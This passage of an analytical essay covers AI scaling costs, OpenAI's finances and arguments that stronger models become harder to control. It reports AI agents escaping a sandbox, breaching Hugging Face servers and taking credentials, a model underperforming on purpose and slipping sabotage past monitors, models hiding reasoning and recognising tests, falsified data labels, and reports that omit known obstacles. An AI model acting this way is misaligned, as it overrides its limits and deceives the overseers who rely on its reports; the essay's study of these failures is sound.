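Ord's comparison with pretraining was more speculative. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Ord again doubled the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, which means one GPT-sized step would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. He thought this fitted how little information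 reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total training bill at first because developers had done so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the bill by only about 9%. Once the two use equal compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that OpenAI was probably close. He estimated that another millionfold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five whole data centres and using as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

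He concluded that thinking time was the main thing left to scale. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question.

### How long does the cost last?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but disputes how long those answers stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get about 27% of FrontierMath's problems right. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, and although each token cost more, the total cost was about a third as much. Epoch estimated that, very roughly, such costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500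 two years later.

Developers bring the cost down by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a technique called distillation, and by training models to reason in fewer words. Better chips also reduce the cost. Epoch acknowledged that distilled models tend to be more brittle and look best on benchmarks, so the savings on real work may be smaller.

Epoch also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 charts, and Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study that Epoch cites, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If OpenAI had found an improvement that large, reinforcement learning would be as efficient as longer thinking, and the same gain would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000. But that study used far less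 compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that Ord's slope could change.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers another reason why rising bills may not be alarming. Models now take on larger tasks, which cost more whether a model or a person does them. If a month-long project costs a hundred times as much as a short one for both, the model is no worse value than before. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably did not depend on an unsustainable rise in compute for each answer.

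Part of Ord's argument is out of date. He wrote when pretraining appeared to have stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026, so longer thinking was not the only way left to improve models. His point about cost at the frontier holds up better. The price declines Epoch reports apply to abilities that models already have, while a company that always wants the most capable system keeps paying what new abilities cost when they first appear.

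### Text, chips and electricity

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much text is left. It puts the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. The first version, in 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

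Training a model on 20 trillion tokens uses about a fifteenth of the 300 trillion tokens in the stock of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow in proportion to the training text, so using the whole stock would take about 225 times as much compute. A developer that tripled its training compute every year would reach that level in about five years.

High-quality text may run out sooner than text overall. Ord has noted that the web holds about 30 times as much text as a GPT-4-sized training run needs, but developers have already used much of the best of it. In his example, a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at prediction without becoming more useful. Developers try to get around the shortage with text written by models, and reinforcement learning produces its own practice material. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell during 2026,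 which shows that a shortage of text had not yet stopped progress in pretraining.

Chips are scarce now. According to an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The processors themselves were not a bottleneck. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply. The world's total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also counts memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6-fold.

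This growth is fast, but agents use up capacity quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near if trends continued. It expected the price of frontier models to rise for those willing to pay, and everyday users to move to smaller models.

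OpenAI could also take a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI) and found that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. Epoch AI also found that final training runs account for only a small fraction of what developers spend on research compute, and that most of the rest supports experiments. OpenAI could therefore train a much larger model without buying more chips, but it would have to run fewer experiments.

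Electricity limits how many chips a company can run. 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each using a little over a kilowatt including cooling, need about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. In October 2025 Altman spoke of commitments for more than 30 gigawatts, about fifteen times as much and around 6% of average US electricity use. Building on that scale is physically possible, but a developer also needs sites, grid connections and permission to build. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, investors worried about new obstacles to building data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

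### OpenAI's bill

OpenAI's customers pay for less than half of what it spends. Investors and business partners cover the rest, in the hope that later revenue will repay them. Most of the public figures come from leaks. The Financial Times obtained a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares it with the company's earlier statements. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) relies on unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances. The Wall Street Journal saw documents with the third-quarter results, which Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

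| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending to 2030, as of February 2026 | about $600bn | OpenAI's statement to investors |
| Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030, as of July | about $856bn | Leaked presentation |
| Cash burn, 2026–2030, as of May | about $305bn | Earlier company projection, relayed by Stan |
| Cash burn, 2026–2030, as of July | $278bn | Leaked presentation |
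| Cash burn in 2026 and 2027, as of December | $45bn and $40bn | Unnamed sources |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | Documents the Journal saw |
| Expected revenue in 2027 | $105bn | Unnamed sources |
| Expected revenue in 2030 | $350bn | Leaked presentation |

Stan cautioned that the February figure covered compute while the July figure was described as including infrastructure too, so part of the increase may reflect a change of definition. Projected cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds the cash a company takes in, fell while projected spending rose because partners are financing much of the construction. Those partners need to recoup their money, and if OpenAI's revenue falls short, they could be left with expensive data centres and no one to rent them.

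The forecasts have been unreliable over much shorter periods. In February OpenAI expected to burn about $25 billion in 2026, according to Fakti's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), which relays reporting from The Information. By December the forecast had risen about 80%, to $45 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) repeats the new figure and says OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

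In the third quarter OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, based on the adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that Jin reported. Revenue had grown by about half in three months, so its margin was improving even though its loss was slightly larger. In the same quarter Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Epoch estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that period. A frontier developer can evidently come close to covering its costs while it scales. OpenAI's losses are therefore weak evidence that scaling cannot pay for itself, and may have more to do with its prices, its products and how far ahead it is buying compute.

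Investors have nevertheless become more cautious. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In the autumn it sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then scaled back the round. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that by late November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that the total might reach $20 billion. The Information reported in December that unsold servers and falling rental rates were raising doubts about demand for Nvidia's chips, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's account of a shortage. Lower rental rates would help OpenAI as a customer but hurt the companies that finance its data centres.

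Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the biggest cloud companies, including OpenAI's partners and their competitors, would invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. But even the larger of OpenAI's plans, $856 billion through 2030, implies that its spending will grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. If it kept tripling that amount each year, it would spend $650 billion from 2026 through 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029 alone. To stay within the plan, it can increase its spending by only about 65% a year on average.

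That difference matters because, according to Altman's first observation, each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same amount. A company that triples its spending every year reaches the next tenfold increase in about two years. At 65% annual growth, it takes more than four and a half years. Cheaper chips would shorten both times, but OpenAI would still need another source of improvement to keep up its recent pace.

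### Cheaper algorithms

Better algorithms are the main candidate, because they let a developer get the same performance from less compute. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because researchers measure different things.

The low figure estimates the effect of better algorithms alone. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. Some of that came from cheaper hardware and from companies cutting prices to compete. When they removed the effect of hardware and looked only at open models, whose prices leave less room for such cuts, the price still fell about threefold a year.

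The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares how much training compute developers needed to match an ability that another model already had. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, because a follower knows it is possible and can train on the leader's answers. A 60-fold saving for followers therefore doesn't mean that the leader can make its next model with a sixtieth of the compute.

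Estimates based on prices can be even larger. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites an earlier Epoch finding that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It suggests that cheap open models forced other companies to lower their prices, which would look like technical progress in price data. Epoch has since called its price trends poor evidence on this question, because they left out reasoning models and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks.

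Even the low estimate would make a large difference to OpenAI. If spending grows by 65% a year and algorithms improve threefold, the company's effective compute grows about fivefold a year, before counting better chips. If spending triples instead, effective compute grows ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, growth is about a quarter slower under the lower spending, whereas it would be more than half slower if algorithms didn't improve. But researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower spending could also slow algorithmic progress.

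### AI that does AI research

OpenAI hopes that AI will speed up the search for better algorithms. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the company claimed that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

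OpenAI calculated that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting each eight hours of a coding agent's running time as one agent-workday. Until June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. The median member of the organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

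The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as much as one that succeeds. It may still sound like three additional researchers for each human one, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI also reported that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing capacity had grown too. The agents' success rates, as judged by an AI system, rose between January and July, though people still often had to step in on the longer tasks.

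OpenAI did not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measurements would imply. If agents made 80% of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about 3.6 times as fast, because the remaining human work would take up most of the time. OpenAI also named compute as a limit that may matter more as others ease.

In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on the agents was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, $600 a day would become about $2.5 million a day within a year, so the growth must slow long before then.

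AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if each improvement speeds up the work enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. If better models double the pace at which researchers test ideas, but the next equally useful idea takes three times as many tests to find, progress slows down. Researchers also need chips to run more experiments, and faster experiments don't supply them.

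So far there is little sign of a self-sustaining loop outside OpenAI's own measurements. Automated research may have contributed to the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, but Cunningham and his colleagues at METR saw no matching acceleration in capabilities. Naam found AI reliable on 16-minute tasks, which are far shorter than a research programme. In November, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's index.

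This evidence counts against a loop that has already taken off, but OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, is still more than a year away. The company had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to Fakti, citing The Information. If it burns about $40 billion in 2027 as expected, it can reach that date without raising much more money. The years after that are harder to finance, because most of the spending in the $856 billion plan falls in them and the plan assumes revenue nearly ten times that of 2026.

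## Why might each step make the models harder to control?

OpenAI may find the money for further scaling, and its larger models may turn out to be generally intelligent. A second group of critics expects roughly that, and fears that nobody will be able to control the result. They worry less about people misusing AI than about training itself, which they think gives developers less and less reason to trust a model's aims as it gets stronger. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

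1. Training rewards behaviour that a person or a program can check.
2. Stronger models get harder and more varied work, so they meet more situations unlike their training.
3. People can check a smaller share of what stronger models do.
4. So confidence in the models' aims falls as their capability rises.

If developers reward a coding agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to write correct code, or it may learn to make tests pass by any means available. Both habits earn the same reward if the tests are good and the agent can't tamper with them. The difference appears later, when someone gives the agent a job where cheating is easier than succeeding. A programmer will probably notice the cheating in a short script, but not in a hundred thousand lines written overnight.

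The conclusion is only about how confident people can be in a model's aims, which could be excellent even if nobody can verify them. To predict a catastrophe, critics must also argue that the aims are likely to be wrong, that a model with wrong aims would resist correction, and that it would succeed. They disagree about how likely each of these is and about what would help.

### Russell, Bengio, and Yudkowsky and Soares

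Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019), before language models were in wide use, that a more capable machine does more damage when its objective is incomplete. People usually build AI by giving a machine an objective to pursue, but they are bad at writing down everything they care about. Russell also argued that the machine has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off.

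Russell's remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence of it. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper he wrote with colleagues, gives the mathematics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the machine's owner. If the machine acts without asking, the average result is +2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, the average is +5, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone. But an owner who can't tell the two apart and guesses will allow each half the time, for an average of +1, and the machine would then do better by ignoring the owner. Russell's remedy therefore gets weaker as people become less able to check the machine's work.

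Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, attributes more of the risk to agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals and the ability to act on them. Reinforcement learning can teach a system to seize control of its reward, and imitating people can teach it to protect itself. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, whereas OpenAI builds agents. The Scientist AI could also estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

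Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the bleakest view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training keeps whatever internal machinery happens to score well, rather than instilling the aims developers intend, and that this machinery may steer a model toward quite different ones once its circumstances change. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with similarly odd aims would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers would have to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody could try again after failing with a system able to overpower everyone. They want an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence.

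Russell and Bengio both think that a different design could be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will find one soon enough, and they expect disaster, while Bengio considers it an unacceptable risk. Their evolution analogy supports the claim that training can produce unintended aims better than it supports near-certain extinction. Unlike evolution, developers can test a model, find unwanted behavior and retrain it, though this is reassuring only to the extent that they can still find the behavior.

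### What OpenAI's chief scientist accepts

Pachocki now accepts most of this argument. In the September 2026 essay, he wrote that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He added that smarter models operate in environments increasingly different from their training, and that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret.

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes working out what the person meant. Value alignment means that it holds to broad principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting, when the situation is unfamiliar, or when someone is trying to manipulate it. If a manager tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill, a goal-aligned agent tries to cut it, and value alignment keeps the agent from deleting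 another team's only backups to do so, even though the manager forgot to mention them. Pachocki acknowledges that the boundary is blurry, because pursuing a goal well means inferring the values behind it. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and says future systems must keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them.

Developers currently have two main ways to train for alignment:

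- They can reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning. Another AI usually judges the model's actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it is brittle because it depends on which situations the training covered and on how well the model generalises from them.
- They can build on what the model learned in pretraining, which includes a great deal of text about decent people behaving well. Developers add suitable data or steer the model towards that part of what it knows. The weakness is that later training on very hard objectives can teach the model motivated reasoning, in which it bends good-sounding thoughts until they justify whatever reaches the goal.

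Pachocki thought recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably showed such motivated reasoning. Scaling makes both weaknesses worse. A more capable model is used in more situations that its training did not cover, and more reinforcement learning puts more pressure on whatever good habits came from pretraining.

OpenAI's working practices reflect the same doubts. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains frontier models in sealed environments with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them.

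Pachocki doesn't share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about the outcome. He sees real progress in alignment and recommends scaling more slowly and using AI to help with alignment research. But he wrote that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough, which is close to the critics' conclusion.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Without a theory of how models generalise, OpenAI has to watch what they do. It has mainly relied on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If training rewards only the final result, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. If developers also punished it for writing "I could fake this result", it might stop writing the sentence and fake the result anyway. Since o1, OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, and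 Pachocki says it hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to keep it free of such pressure.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki signed along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. A few months later, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) that the method worked because transformers had to write out their reasoning to solve difficult tasks and struggled to keep information out of that reasoning even when told to.

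Both reasons had become weaker by September 2026. Pachocki gave three causes for the decline in monitoring:

- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they mean to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
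- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The last of these is a direct drawback of scaling. The fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI celebrates also means that a model can do more between one written word and the next, which a monitor reading the text can't detect.

OpenAI measured the second cause by giving models instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding a particular word. The results in March 2026 were reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time in long chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning made models worse at following them. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra followed them 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its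 predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

The March and September figures use different lengths, so only the three September ones are directly comparable. But the effect had also reversed, with Astra's control over its reasoning growing during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still investigating why. It was fairly confident that it had not directly graded the reasoning to any significant extent, and it found that the change accompanied Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing anything down.

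Another set of tests measures monitorability. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, sees some or all of the record and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. A grader then compares the monitor's answer with the truth. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out the evidence, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

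These tests didn't involve any attempt to hide. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should still leave traces. That is useful for monitoring, but fewer tasks need written reasoning each time a model gets better at working without a chain of thought.

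The decline continued with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the thezvi newsletter's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts. OpenAI is now developing monitors that examine the network's internal activity instead of the text. These might eventually replace the oversight it is losing, but the company is still checking whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

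### Models that recognise a test

Developers can also put a model in a tempting situation and see what it does, but this is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to find out whether it would.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 tests not used in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to make the models more aware of being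 tested, and more common when they made the models less aware. So part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

Astra detects tests more often than earlier models. Apollo had three days to test it in 2026, and OpenAI published the results. At one high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given the model's awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period.

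Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason extensively about how someone will grade or monitor them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. For instance, a model may infer that a test is measuring persistence and push past an obstacle it would respect in real work. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models, but they are less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave after release.

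### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious failure so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on difficult cybersecurity problems in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents, which ran on an internal research model, escaped that environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* summarises OpenAI's account of what followed. The agents ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials there. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data.

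The agents had separate tasks but coordinated their work through an improvised message board, according to Diario TI. OpenAI later checked how readily its models look for one another on very similar problems. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, 43% included some speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% for GPT-6 Astra. The company said very difficult problems were central to the incident. It said coding agents generally misbehave because they are too eager to finish the task and tend to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

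That explanation fits the critics' first premise well. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks can teach it to finish them by whatever means it finds, and such an agent can attack another company without being hostile towards people. The incident also illustrates how unevenly alignment training generalises. Pachocki noted that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds and went against values they had learned in other settings.

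It is much weaker evidence for the claim that people will permanently lose control. The agents were pursuing a narrow goal, and people stopped them. OpenAI also hadn't been running its misalignment monitors on that evaluation. When it later replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and agents in a recording can't react to a monitor, as Astra sometimes can. In one test, OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much less reasoning.

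A real case in September is therefore better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and the monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Is Astra better aligned?

OpenAI's strongest reply to the control argument is that its newer model behaves better than the older one. That is what one would hope to see if alignment were keeping up, and most of the published comparisons support it:

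| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits infrastructure planted in a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |
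| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an attack on outside targets in a simulated cybersecurity task (UK AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the test with planted infrastructure after the Hugging Face incident, and says it did not create training environments to target that test. It built the test of warnings after Astra finished training. Most of these tests ran without the safeguards that protect the released product. In the office test, for example, adding a policy on when the model should ask for confirmation lowered Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

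Weaker monitoring could explain some of the halving on coding tasks, but probably not all of it. OpenAI took real tasks from its own staff, had each model continue from the same point, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor judged the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, Sol's true total would be about 81 cases, and the monitor would have to miss nearly 60% of Astra's serious cases for the two totals to be equal. That seems unlikely, because serious cases usually involve visible actions such as deleting data. Astra was also more aware of being tested, but the gap was slightly larger when OpenAI left out the cases where either model showed signs of awareness.

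The last row points the other way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra a hard, simulated cybersecurity problem in which internet access seemed to be available by accident, then watched whether it attacked third parties. The 29.2% figure comes from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI's system card gives a lower one, 60 of 499 runs (12%), and it is unclear why they differ. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often reasoned about what was in scope before going ahead anyway, so it had not simply overlooked the limits.

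Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. But in earlier incidents, models from another company had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and a model that holds back only when it believes a system is real will cause harm whenever it makes that mistake.

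Astra is probably better aligned than Sol in the ordinary sense that it oversteps less often in everyday work. But the critics' argument is about how much people can infer about a stronger model from the tests they can run. A model could do better than Sol on every row of the table, and its developers could still be less certain about its aims than they were about Sol's.

### Are the critics looking in the wrong place?

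Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the control argument puts too much weight on the model's aims. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Organisations decide how much power an AI system gets, and usually require it to perform well in less important work first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI much as they control other dangerous technology, with limited permissions, audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They treat deceptive models as an engineering problem and expect adoption to take decades, which leaves time to learn.

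In their view, the Hugging Face incident resulted largely from missing monitors and a leaky container. OpenAI has since improved both, and its layered defences are close to what they recommend. But the incident also poses a problem for their view, because the agents obtained power that nobody had decided to give them, inside a laboratory, before any customer had adopted the model. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't help with that kind of failure. Their approach also relies on monitoring, which OpenAI finds harder with each recent release.

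LeCun objects that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He argues that people want status because evolution made them social animals, and that engineers can build machines without that drive. He would give AI systems fixed objectives and guardrails that they must satisfy whenever they plan an action. The standard reply is Russell's coffee robot, which has no wish to dominate anyone and resists shutdown only to finish its job, much as the agents in July didn't need ambition to act as they did.

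LeCun is also less reassuring about OpenAI than his optimism about AI suggests. In lectures from 2023 he described language models that generate one token at a time as "not controllable", and the guardrails he proposes are for a kind of system that OpenAI isn't building. He dismisses the danger mainly because he doubts that language models will become powerful enough to matter. People who are persuaded by the 2026 results that they might can't rely on that part of his argument.

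### Using AI to align stronger AI

OpenAI's long-term answer is to have AI do much of the alignment research. The company made this official policy in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then and set a four-year goal for solving the core technical problems. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a very large amount of compute. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

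In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team used a model of about GPT-2's ability to label training examples for GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. With the best method, GPT-4 did more than copy the weaker model's mistakes and reached roughly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It fell much further short of its full ability when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that is closer to alignment and where good answers are harder to define.

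Pachocki has revived the plan on a larger scale. He doubts that anyone will soon develop a good theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI. He also points out that earlier advances in alignment came out of research on capabilities. Two examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring, which was possible only once reasoning models existed.

For the plan to work, AI has to become useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this will happen, because they think people couldn't trust a system capable of solving alignment. People also have to recognise good alignment research when they see it. Supporters reply that checking an idea is usually easier than having it. This is often true of proofs, but a flawed alignment method may look convincing and fail only on a later, stronger model. The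 automated researchers must also speed up alignment at least as much as they speed up everything else. The same agents can improve pretraining, where they can use the loss to measure their success immediately.

The 2026 results are most encouraging where success is easy to measure. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in web pages and other material an agent reads. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance of an attacker succeeding at least once in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI also uses auditor agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and OpenAI says they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records. AI is therefore already doing real safety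 work, but mostly by finding failures. Nobody has shown that an automated researcher can work out why a model generalises as it does, or prove that a stronger model will keep its values.

It also matters whether the automated researchers are honest. AISI had Astra assist with safety research in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals. In Apollo's research task, however, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and when questioned afterward it sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. It produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The 17-in-10,000 rate is much lower than Sol's, but at that rate a laboratory that ran a million such tasks would have to find about 1,700 with false data.

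Such errors become more serious as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) considers how a model could corrupt the research that later safety decisions depend on, for instance by altering evaluation results or misleading researchers about experiments. Passages quoted by thezvi acknowledge that such corrupted work might look ordinary. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which makes it the company's best candidate yet for an automated researcher. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

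## Does releasing models step by step make the path safer?

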